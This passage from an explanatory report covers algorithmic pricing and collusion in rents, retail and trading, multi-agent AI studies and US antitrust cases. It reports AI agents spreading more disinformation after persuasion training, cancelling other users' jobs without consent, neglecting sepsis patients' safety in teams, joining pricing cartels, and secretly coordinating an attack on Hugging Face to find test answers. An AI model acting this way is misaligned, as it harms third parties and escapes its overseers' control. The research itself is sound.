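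Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the allergy-medicine market. They estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, and lowered consumer surplus by 4 percent. They observed the prices and the timing of the changes, but these estimates depend on a comparison with a hypothetical market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously.

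This explanation doesn't fit the German petrol market well where only one of two stations adopts pricing software, because Assad and colleagues found no increase there, but it could still apply where both do. Brown and MacKay show that if every seller commits to a formula that responds to its rivals' prices, simple linear formulas can support prices as high as the monopoly level, without any scheme of cooperation and punishment. They therefore suggest that the German result may reflect collusion or this kind of mutual commitment, but prices alone are not enough to tell which.

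A fast seller can also use its speed more aggressively. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, a later theoretical paper by Brown and MacKay, the fast seller commits to a lasting rule that makes high prices the rival's best choice. This works even against a rival too short-sighted to sustain collusion, and it can leave customers worse off than full collusion would. In simulations where the rival was a learning program, prices quickly reached this outcome. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon's algorithm did something similar by finding products whose prices rivals tended to match and then raising those prices. Amazon rejects the allegation.

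### Repricing tools on Amazon

Many independent merchants on Amazon use repricing tools, which automatically adjust prices in response to competitors' prices. In 2016, Chen, Mislove and Wilson looked for these merchants by checking whose prices closely tracked a target, such as the lowest price for the same product. Lee credits them with showing that such tools were already widespread. Like the German study, theirs inferred the use of software from price patterns. It did not show that the software raised prices or learned anything.

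Most repricing tools follow fixed rules rather than learning, but those rules can still interact to produce results that nobody wanted. Brown and MacKay describe two merchants on Amazon who used such rules to price the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million. Neither rule was harmful by itself, and the harm to customers was negligible because hardly anyone would buy a book at that price.

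Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* measured how prices changed when merchants began to use algorithmic pricing tools. At first, the tools increased competition. Merchants who adopted one cut their prices by 16.9 percent, and market prices fell by 9.7 percent. The companies that sell the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4 percent.

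After a reset, prices typically fell step by step until the next reset, much like the cycles in Klein's simulations. In Musolff's model, the average price over such a cycle is the monopoly price, and prices could rise substantially if resetting spread. Resetting was still rare in the data, even though Musolff had selected products with at least one merchant who used a repricing tool.

This is good evidence that pricing software can harm customers, but people designed the resets to raise prices, so the harm did not come from an emergent strategy. That holds even if the merchants who bought the tool did not understand its effect. Under the grades used for language-model sellers, the vendor requested the high prices, while a merchant may only have tolerated them.

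A more recent study, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), suggests that learning programs can also lower prices. It simulates sellers whose programs choose both prices and advertising bids. When searching takes customers a lot of effort, the programs learn to bid less against each other, which reduces the sellers' costs and leads to lower prices. Amazon data show a pattern consistent with this, although the researchers had to estimate both the effort of searching and the use of algorithms. The programs still coordinate, but some of the customers' gain comes out of the platform's advertising income.

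### Rent-setting software

The best study of rents is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). Large US landlords use software that recommends a rent for each flat. Before 2017, two products dominated the market, RealPage's YieldStar and LRO from its competitor Rainmaker. RealPage then bought LRO. Calder-Wang and Kim used press releases, old industry surveys and social media profiles to work out which management companies used which product. They combined this with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used such software.

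Software that recommends rents to landlords could affect rents in two ways. It might help each landlord respond faster to the market, or it might recommend the rents that maximise the joint profit of all its users. In a recession, a landlord who responds quickly cuts the rent and fills more flats, whereas coordination keeps rents up and leaves more flats empty. In a boom, both effects raise rents.

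During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the pricing software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than comparable buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty flats. The software therefore made rents more responsive to market conditions, and someone who studied only the recovery could have mistaken this for coordination.

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. This suggests coordination because, as more buildings adopt the product, faster responses alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. However, local increases in landlords' costs could produce the same pattern.

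They therefore estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between buildings and used this to test whether each landlord maximised its own profit or the joint profit of all users of the same software. For each building, they calculated what costs would explain its rents in each case. The costs implied by the correct explanation should be unrelated to outside factors that affect rents only through landlords' profit margins. Joint profit maximisation explained the rents better among YieldStar users and, before the takeover, among LRO users. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups.

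Calder-Wang and Kim found coordination within each product but not between the two, which suggests that the common software was responsible, for example because it pooled its customers' data or used the same method for all of them. If separate programs had learned to keep rents high by reacting to each other, one might expect coordination between the products as well. Calder-Wang and Kim never saw the algorithms and do not try to explain how the coordination arose. RealPage settled a US Justice Department lawsuit over its software in November 2025.

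Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month per flat in 2019. They estimate the national total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for the 4.2 million flats they count comes to $1.26 billion.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a much higher cost in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). According to the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC), the estimate was $70 a month per flat and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The two estimates are based on similar numbers of flats, so they differ mainly in the rent increase per flat.

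The Council of Economic Advisers calculated how much coordination between landlords would cost, using demand estimates from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. In those estimates, a building that raises its rent by 1 percent loses 4.79 percent of its demand, but if all buildings do so, total demand falls by only 1.93 percent. According to its appendix, the Council assumed that sensitivity to rent fell in a straight line from the first number to the second as more flats in a city used the software. It acknowledges there that in reality this sensitivity would also change with the level of rents. The $25 figure is the better estimate because it comes with a test of whether landlords behaved as if they were coordinating, whereas the Council did not test for coordination.

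There is also reason to expect a modest effect, because apartment buildings are usually almost full, as Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol note on PYMNTS. If one landlord raises the rent, its neighbours have few empty flats for the tenants who leave, so they put little pressure on its rent even without coordination. Landlords therefore have less to gain from coordinating.

Even the finding of coordination may have a more innocent explanation. Landlords who pool their data know more about demand, which can change rents even if each landlord maximises only its own profit. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to separate this effect from collusion, described in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026). If shared information explains most of the $25, tenants still paid it, but requiring the software to maximise each landlord's profit separately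 would not lower their rents.

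## Costs that fall on third parties

The extra $25 a month that Calder-Wang and Kim attribute to rent coordination goes from tenants to landlords. If a higher rent leaves a flat empty, both lose, because a would-be tenant goes without the flat and the landlord earns nothing from it.

### Transfers and lost trades

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and is not part of the decision-maker's objective. If a firm's pricing program raises prices, the customers' losses and a rival firm's gain are externalities. Money the program loses for its own firm by mistake is not, because the firm's profit is the program's objective. Economists call effects that work only through prices "pecuniary" externalities and often set them aside, because in a fully competitive market the seller gains what the buyer loses. That reasoning fails when sellers can keep prices well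 above cost, because some trades that would benefit both sides no longer happen.

The standard duopoly shows how much is at stake. Consumer surplus has an exact formula under logit demand:

consumer surplus = m × ln(exp((a − p_1)/m) + exp((a − p_2)/m) + 1)

The surplus is an average over all potential customers, including those who buy nothing. At the competitive price, each exponential is about 8.23, so the surplus is 0.25 × ln(17.47), or 0.715. At the monopoly price, each exponential is about 1.35, so the surplus is 0.25 × ln(3.70), or 0.327. The middle column of the table assumes that both sellers charge the same price and shows a profit gain of 0.85, the average that Calvano and colleagues' programs reached.

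| | Competitive price (1.473) | Profit gain of 0.85 (price 1.767) | Monopoly price (1.925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.452 | 0.327 |
| Joint profit of the two firms | 0.446 | 0.641 | 0.675 |
| Total | 1.161 | 1.092 | 1.002 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 5.7% | 16.4% | 27.0% |

Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price costs customers 0.388 and earns the firms 0.229 between them. The difference of 0.159 is the deadweight loss, which nobody receives. At the monopoly price, 73.0 percent of potential customers still buy, and each pays 0.452 more, which transfers 0.330 to the firms. Another 21.3 percent stop buying. The firms lose the margin of 0.473 on each of those sales, or 0.101 in total, and the customers who leave lose 0.058. These two losses add up to the deadweight loss.

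With a profit gain of 0.85, customers lose 0.263, the firms gain 0.195 and the net loss is about 0.069. The programs collect 85 percent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring but cause only 43 percent of the net loss. Raising the price to the monopoly level would add little profit but drive away about as many customers as the first increase did, and each of those lost sales would destroy more value because the price would be further above cost. The net loss is 6 percent of total value, but customers lose 37 percent of their surplus. Which figure matters more depends on whether one cares how value is divided between customers and firms.

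### When a market corrects the harm

The programs' reward doesn't account for harm to customers. While searching for reward, the programs find behaviour that increases both their reward and the harm, and the people harmed cannot make that behaviour unprofitable. About a fifth of customers leave at the monopoly price, but the firms lose only 0.101 from their departure, compared with the 0.330 they collect from those who stay.

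Competition corrects a harm like this if a rival can profit by treating the harmed people better, for example by undercutting a seller who has mistakenly set a high price. It does not help if the rival expects a costly reaction, or if buyers cannot see the harm before they buy. It also does not help people who are not customers, because they cannot switch to a rival.

Another remedy is to put a price on the harm, such as the tax Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. If a factory pays for each tonne of smoke it emits, its objective includes the cost of the smoke. The tax has to fall on the harm itself. In the duopoly, for example, a tax on each sale would raise prices further.

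Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can sometimes bargain instead. If the customers paid the firms between 0.229 and 0.388 per potential customer to return to competitive prices, both sides would gain. But thousands of strangers would first have to find out that prices were too high, then organise and agree on how to split the payment.

### Trading agents that hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied learning agents in a simulated financial market. An asset takes a new true value each period, and only two speculators know it. They trade with noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and with information-insensitive investors, who buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders.

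When two speculators know that the asset is worth more than usual, each does best to buy it, but every purchase raises the price and reduces both speculators' profits. If there are many information-insensitive investors, and ignoring noise, the two competing speculators move the price two thirds of the way from its average to the true value. If they formed a cartel, they would cut each order by a quarter, move the price only halfway and earn 12.5 percent more.

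Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs as the speculators and had them choose among 15 order sizes. Over 1,000 sessions with little noise, the average profit gain was about 0.75, which put trading profits about 10 percent above the competitive level. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the gain fell to zero.

The researchers then looked for punishment by adding an unexpected order that moved the price against the trained programs. The programs did not react to a tiny disturbance, but after larger ones they traded more aggressively for a period or two, by similar amounts regardless of the disturbance's size. This fits a price-trigger strategy, in which speculators hold back until the price moves past some threshold. Dou and colleagues report that no local change of strategy would have been more profitable. This is a weaker test than the one Lopes de Moraes and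 De Losso ran on pricing programs, which searched for the best possible strategy.

With a lot of noise, the programs ignored such disturbances but still earned more than they would have under competition. When a large order loses a lot of money through bad luck, the program gives it a low value in its table. It then avoids large orders and never learns that its estimate was wrong. When good luck makes an estimate too high, the program repeats the order and soon corrects the estimate. The programs therefore settle on small orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", to distinguish it from the "artificial intelligence" of the price triggers.

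The speculators' extra profit comes mainly from the information-insensitive investors when price triggers sustain it, and mainly from the noise traders when biased learning does. Within a single trade, one side's profit is the other's loss. The wider harm is that prices reflect less of what the speculators know, which affects anyone who relies on those prices.

A speculator with a better algorithm could in principle trade more aggressively and end the arrangement. Dou and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the other speculators would upgrade too until nobody made much profit. This prediction about firms does not come from their simulations. In pricing, den Boer and colleagues found that each firm gains by installing a different algorithm.

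The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per millisecond, that would take from most of one trading day to more than eight years of trading days. But the simulated speculators learn what the asset was worth at the end of every period, and real traders seldom learn that within a millisecond.

### Trading agents that manipulate prices

In a follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the programs could also plan, meaning they predicted how today's order would affect later prices. The market included feedback traders, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. The programs learned to create bubbles together and then sell to these traders.

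Suppose news raises the true value of a share from 100 to 110. The speculators buy at 108 and keep buying. Feedback traders join in and push the price to 120, and the speculators sell to them at an average of 118. When the price returns to 110, the feedback traders have lost an average of 8 on each share they bought from the speculators.

A bubble is harder to coordinate than a high price. Once the bubble is large, each speculator does best to sell before the others. Punishment is also weak, because a speculator who breaks from the plan early leaves no large bubble for the others to use against it. When feedback trading was strong, the programs still learned, without communicating, a more elaborate set of price triggers that dealt with both problems.

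The feedback traders lose money directly. The result depends on them continuing to follow prices despite their losses, or on new traders replacing those who stop. The extra volatility also harms others. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, considers this result more worrying for regulators than the first, because it threatens the market's stability as well as its efficiency.

Both results come from simulations. Goldstein argues that they should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm does not behave differently in a laboratory. That is a fair argument when the algorithm is just a table of numbers, but it does not show that the simulated market resembles a real one. Goldstein also acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

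Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" in the first study because it implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing, while the study's abstract rules out "agreement, communication, or intent". The objection to the word is reasonable, but it does not affect the finding about cost, because the other investors lose the same amount whatever the speculators' behaviour is called.

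### Messages tuned to win an audience

In pricing and trading, customers and investors lose because the agents compete too little. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a harm caused by competition. They had two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred.

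El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second method, the models also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. Neither method rewarded falsehood, and the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training with the second method, the models won between 50.5 and 57.5 percent of contests against their untrained versions. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, found harmful content in their messages before and after training.

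| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

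Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, the untrained model did not mention the material of a watch case, while the trained model said it was silicone, which the product description did not support. In another, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6 percent, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Each test used 1,024 products, candidates or stories. If the models wrote one message for each, Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. Its misleading sales pitches rose only from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance.

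The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, even though the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the sales gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 percent.

The study also does not show that the falsehoods won the contests. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou confirmed that the training made messages more persuasive to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. That test did not measure whether the descriptions were accurate.

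El and Zou point out that when the harm does occur, it usually falls on the public, not on the organisation that uses the model. How far a market can correct this depends on who was misled. A buyer whose watch case turns out not to be silicone can return it and leave a bad review, which costs the seller something. Someone who believes a false post hasn't bought anything, so they have nothing to return. A false campaign statement can also affect people who never read it, because they live with the result of the election.

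### Agents that share a resource

An agent that acts for one person can also harm the people other agents act for. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with teams in which each person had their own agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for. In a typical case, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. The researchers indicated how urgent their jobs were, and the score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result.

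| | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages | One agent each, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

This resembles the pricing case in that no agent's instructions covered the other users' jobs, yet every token an agent spent left fewer for those jobs. Here, however, the group got less done overall, so nobody's gain made up for the losses. Selfishness was only part of the problem, since many agents in larger teams never did anything. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could exchange messages, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Teams also spent tokens on work they did not finish.

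GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually had a higher group total than other runs of the same scenario, even though some users lost jobs they hadn't agreed to give up.

In a booking system for a full clinic, each urgent patient's agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70 percent of cases and a single Opus 5 agent in 85 percent. Teams using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 57 percent and a single agent in 93 percent. Opus 5 agents often avoided displacing anyone by booking the urgent patient for a later day, so their caution harmed their own principals rather than third parties.

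In a third setting, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one person made a special request. Teams of agents honoured it about half as often as a single agent did. The person's agent had almost always sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent finished before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Agents then honoured the request in 73 percent of reruns, compared with 46 percent when checkout was not blocked. Much of this harm therefore came from bad timing, and a change to the ordering platform could prevent it. The fourth setting, in which programmers' agents competed to get their fixes into a software release, produced a smaller gap of 11 to 15 percentage points.

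Sometimes the cost falls mostly on the people who use the agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents all reasoned alike and crowded onto one road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the emptier road. The group's average journey was about 71 minutes, but the agents averaged 80 and the people 44.

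### Harm that falls between tasks

The rewards in these cases leave out the harm, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, stated the harm in the task and found that teams of agents could still neglect it. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test used 100 synthetic patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

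The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No agent could meet both, because the first goal requires catching 27 of the 28 cases, which costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. A limit of $1,000 pays for only 14 treatments, so even a perfect program would send half of the sepsis patients home. Every missed case saves the hospital $3,500, so the hospital saves more money as more patients die.

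Srinivasan and colleagues gave this task either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the work into eight parts. The share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. With Mythos Preview, the gap corresponds to 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

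The pattern in those figures, where stronger models make less safe teams, did not hold in a second task. The agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. The most viewed articles were mostly false, so the agents had to trade accuracy against views. Teams did worse than a single agent by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models. In a further test on consulting proposals, the gap was clearest with Opus 4.1.

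The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. Each programmer had a small part to finish, but patients' safety depended on how the parts worked together. Team members were less likely to test the whole program, notice the danger, or fix it once they noticed it.

Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence that these behaviours explain most of the gap, but it is not proof, because something else could have caused both the lack of attention to the harm and the bad result. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had access to the outcome of each run, which could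 have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any part of it. All the models came from Anthropic, so other developers' models may behave differently.

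In a real hospital, the harm would fall on patients, who have no dealings with the agents. Patients who die cannot switch to another hospital, so the hospital would have to notice the deaths itself, even while its accounts showed a saving.

### Cooperation at whose expense

Much of this evidence makes cooperation look desirable. The researchers sharing a token budget and the clinic's patients both needed the agents involved to cooperate more. Training agents never to coordinate would make such failures worse.

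In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how training for a good quality can also produce an unwanted one. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to other agents. This contributed to an incident in which a group of its agents, looking for the answers to their own security tests, used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

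Anderson also reports that Anthropic traced the cartels in the vending-machine tests partly to training that made Claude harder for other agents to exploit, and that Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs still saw Opus 4.8 join cartels, though less often than its predecessor, so Anderson's report that the behaviour disappeared is too strong.

Collusion and useful cooperation can both harm outsiders. Two firms that jointly develop a better product, for example, hurt their rivals. A more useful test than harm alone is whether the agents' principals would still gain from the arrangement if they had to compensate everyone who lost by it. Sharing a token budget well passes easily because it gets more work done with the same resources. The pricing programs fail because, at the monopoly price, the firms gain 0.229 but would owe their customers 0.388. Agents that agree on minimum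 prices over a private channel, as in Anthropic's experiment, also fail if customers lose more than the sellers gain.

The test compares totals, so it can approve an arrangement in which nobody receives compensation. The takeovers in the shared-budget experiment may well pass, since they usually coincided with more valuable work for the group, but the researcher whose job another agent cancelled would still find it unfinished.

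## What competition law counts as an agreement

US competition law punishes agreements between competitors, not high prices as such. Two managers who agree to fix a price commit a crime, but if two programs reach the same price by trial and error, their owners have probably done nothing unlawful, even though customers in the standard duopoly lose the same amount either way.

### Why courts look for an agreement

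Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court has limited this to unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would ban most business. All three require at least two parties, so a seller that decides by itself to charge more has not entered into any of them. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), a case about hotel-pricing software, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated the standard position that price rises can be "fully consistent with a free, competitive market".

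The parties need not write anything down or even speak. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about the same software, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, lists phrases that judges use for the required state of mind, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". In law, a tacit agreement is a commitment that the parties never put into words, and it can be illegal. It is easily confused with what economists call tacit collusion, a pattern of high prices that sellers sustain by anticipating each other's reactions. Such a pattern is legal by itself.

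If there is an agreement, its type determines what else the plaintiffs must prove. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets are illegal "per se", which means the court does not ask whether they did harm. Courts judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason", weighing the damage to competition against any benefits.

Lawyers have long argued over whether competition law leaves out too much by focusing on agreement. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that if a few sellers each keep prices high because they expect the others to do the same, a court has no sensible order to give them, since no rational seller could obey an order to ignore its rivals' likely reactions. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that such sellers have in effect accepted one another's offers by their conduct, which courts could treat as an agreement. Courts have generally sided with Turner. Posner, by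 then a federal judge, wrote in a 2015 case about the price of text messages that tacit collusion does not violate Section 1.

### From similar prices to an agreement

Conspirators rarely leave a signed contract, so courts let plaintiffs prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence. Plaintiffs start with parallel conduct, meaning similar behaviour by competitors, such as raising prices in the same month. This is never enough alone, because each firm may have reacted independently to the same costs or customers.

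Plaintiffs therefore also need plus factors, which are facts that point to an agreement. The Third Circuit names three types: a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firms' own interests that makes sense only if they were not competing, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

The first two types of evidence carry little weight in a market with few sellers. Even without a conspiracy, every seller in such a market would like higher prices and may hesitate to undercut its rivals, because they would notice and respond. Evidence of the third type usually decides these cases.

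Competitors can also agree through a supplier or agent. This is called a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier or agent as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. Courts also require a rim, an agreement connecting the competitors to each other. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors to demand a minimum ticket price at cinemas that showed their films later. Each letter listed all eight recipients. The Supreme Court inferred a rim because every distributor knew that the plan depended on the others and went along with it.

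US enforcers have applied the same reasoning to software. According to *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, enforcers argued that a vendor can invite competitors to act together and that a competitor can accept by signing up, even if the competitors never deal with each other directly.

People can use an algorithm to carry out an agreement they have already made. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with other sellers and using software to maintain them. Such cases are legally straightforward because people made the agreement before using the software.

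### One vendor and two appeals courts

Cendyn sells hotels a program called GuestRev that recommends room prices at least once a day. Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued Cendyn and its customers, and trial judges dismissed both cases before hearing any evidence. At that stage, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide only whether those allegations make an illegal agreement plausible.

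| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Each hotel's separate licence helped to raise prices | The hotels agreed with each other through Cendyn |
| Rivals' non-public data | Guests did not allege that Cendyn pooled it | Guests alleged that each hotel's recommendations drew on all the hotels' current prices and occupancy |
| Recommendations accepted | 90 percent of the time | 90 percent of the time |
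| Overriding a recommendation | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did it |
| Appeals court's decision | Dismissal upheld, August 2025 | Dismissal reversed, July 2026 |

The Las Vegas guests had claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations, but they dropped this claim on appeal. That left only the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit noted that a licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software. The licence did not set the hotel's prices or stop it from taking advice elsewhere. The hotels had also signed up at different times over about a decade, starting with Caesars in 2004.

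The judges compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all then charge extra for a late check-out, but each would still compete just as hard for the others' guests. The comparison fits software that supplies facts about customers better than software that reacts to rivals' prices. Cendyn's GuestRev included a tool that collected competitors' public prices, and if a hotel's software matches price cuts quickly, its rivals have less to gain from cutting. Separate licences could therefore weaken competition even if none of them mentions room prices.

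The Ninth Circuit panel's ruling exempts less shared pricing software from scrutiny than the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* argues. The judges wrote that their analysis might change if Cendyn had passed hotels' confidential data to other hotels, and they did not decide whether a firm may hand binding pricing decisions to an outside party. GuestRev had an "autopilot" setting that uploaded its prices directly, so a hotel that never intervened would come close to that undecided case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the guests' appeal in April 2026.

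The Atlantic City guests kept the claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. They alleged that every hotel knew its competitors were giving the same program live, non-public data and receiving recommendations based on the combined data. Cendyn allegedly reserved overrides for "extreme circumstances". One of its executives had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. The guests also alleged that in 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them.

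The Third Circuit inferred from these allegations that the hotels could plausibly have agreed to fix prices through Cendyn. It treated their use of the software and the simultaneous price rises as parallel conduct. The most important plus factor was the exchange of confidential data, because a firm that competes independently rarely has a good reason to let its rivals benefit from such information. The judges added that a casino hotel has an extra reason to cut room prices when rooms are empty, because it also earns money from gambling. They could "think of no other explanation" for a hotel not doing so than confidence that its rivals would not cut their prices.

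That last inference is the weakest part of the ruling. US consumer prices rose by more than 14 percent between 2019 and 2022, so a 25 percent increase in room prices was only about 9 percent after inflation. The court notes in a footnote that gambling fell from about 72 percent of the Atlantic City industry's revenue in 2017 to 55 percent in 2019, while rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. Changes in accounting may explain part of this shift, but if rooms had become more valuable in themselves, the hotels had less reason to fill them cheaply to attract gamblers. Better forecasts or faster reactions to rivals could also raise prices. The inference about shared data doesn't depend on any of this.

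The two courts drew different conclusions from the 90 percent acceptance rate. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that hotels might accept recommendations because they trusted them or found it convenient. The Third Circuit treated the rate as evidence that hotels had committed to following the recommendations. The rate alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because a hotel with an excellent independent adviser would also take its advice most of the time.

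Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Atlantic City ruling as the first in which a federal appeals court let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict between the two appeals courts that could interest the Supreme Court. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, instead sees an emerging consensus that claims tend to survive if the plaintiffs allege that a vendor pooled competitors' confidential data, and to fail otherwise.

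The consensus reading fits the facts better, because the two groups of guests alleged different things. But under that reading, much depends on how judges interpret a complaint. The trial judge in New Jersey found no allegation that Cendyn pooled the data, while the appeals judges found several in the same complaint.

The guests have not yet proved their claims. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide how the software works or whether any hotel broke the law. The court sent the case back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence to support their claims.

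### The RealPage settlements

The litigation over RealPage's rent-setting software has gone further than the hotel cases, but it has also ended mostly in settlements rather than findings. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave RealPage non-public data on their rents and tenants, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors.

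RealPage agreed to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without admitting anything. A court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Its main terms apply to different parts of the software:

| Part of the software | What RealPage agreed to |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Use no non-public data from other owners' buildings, with limited exceptions |
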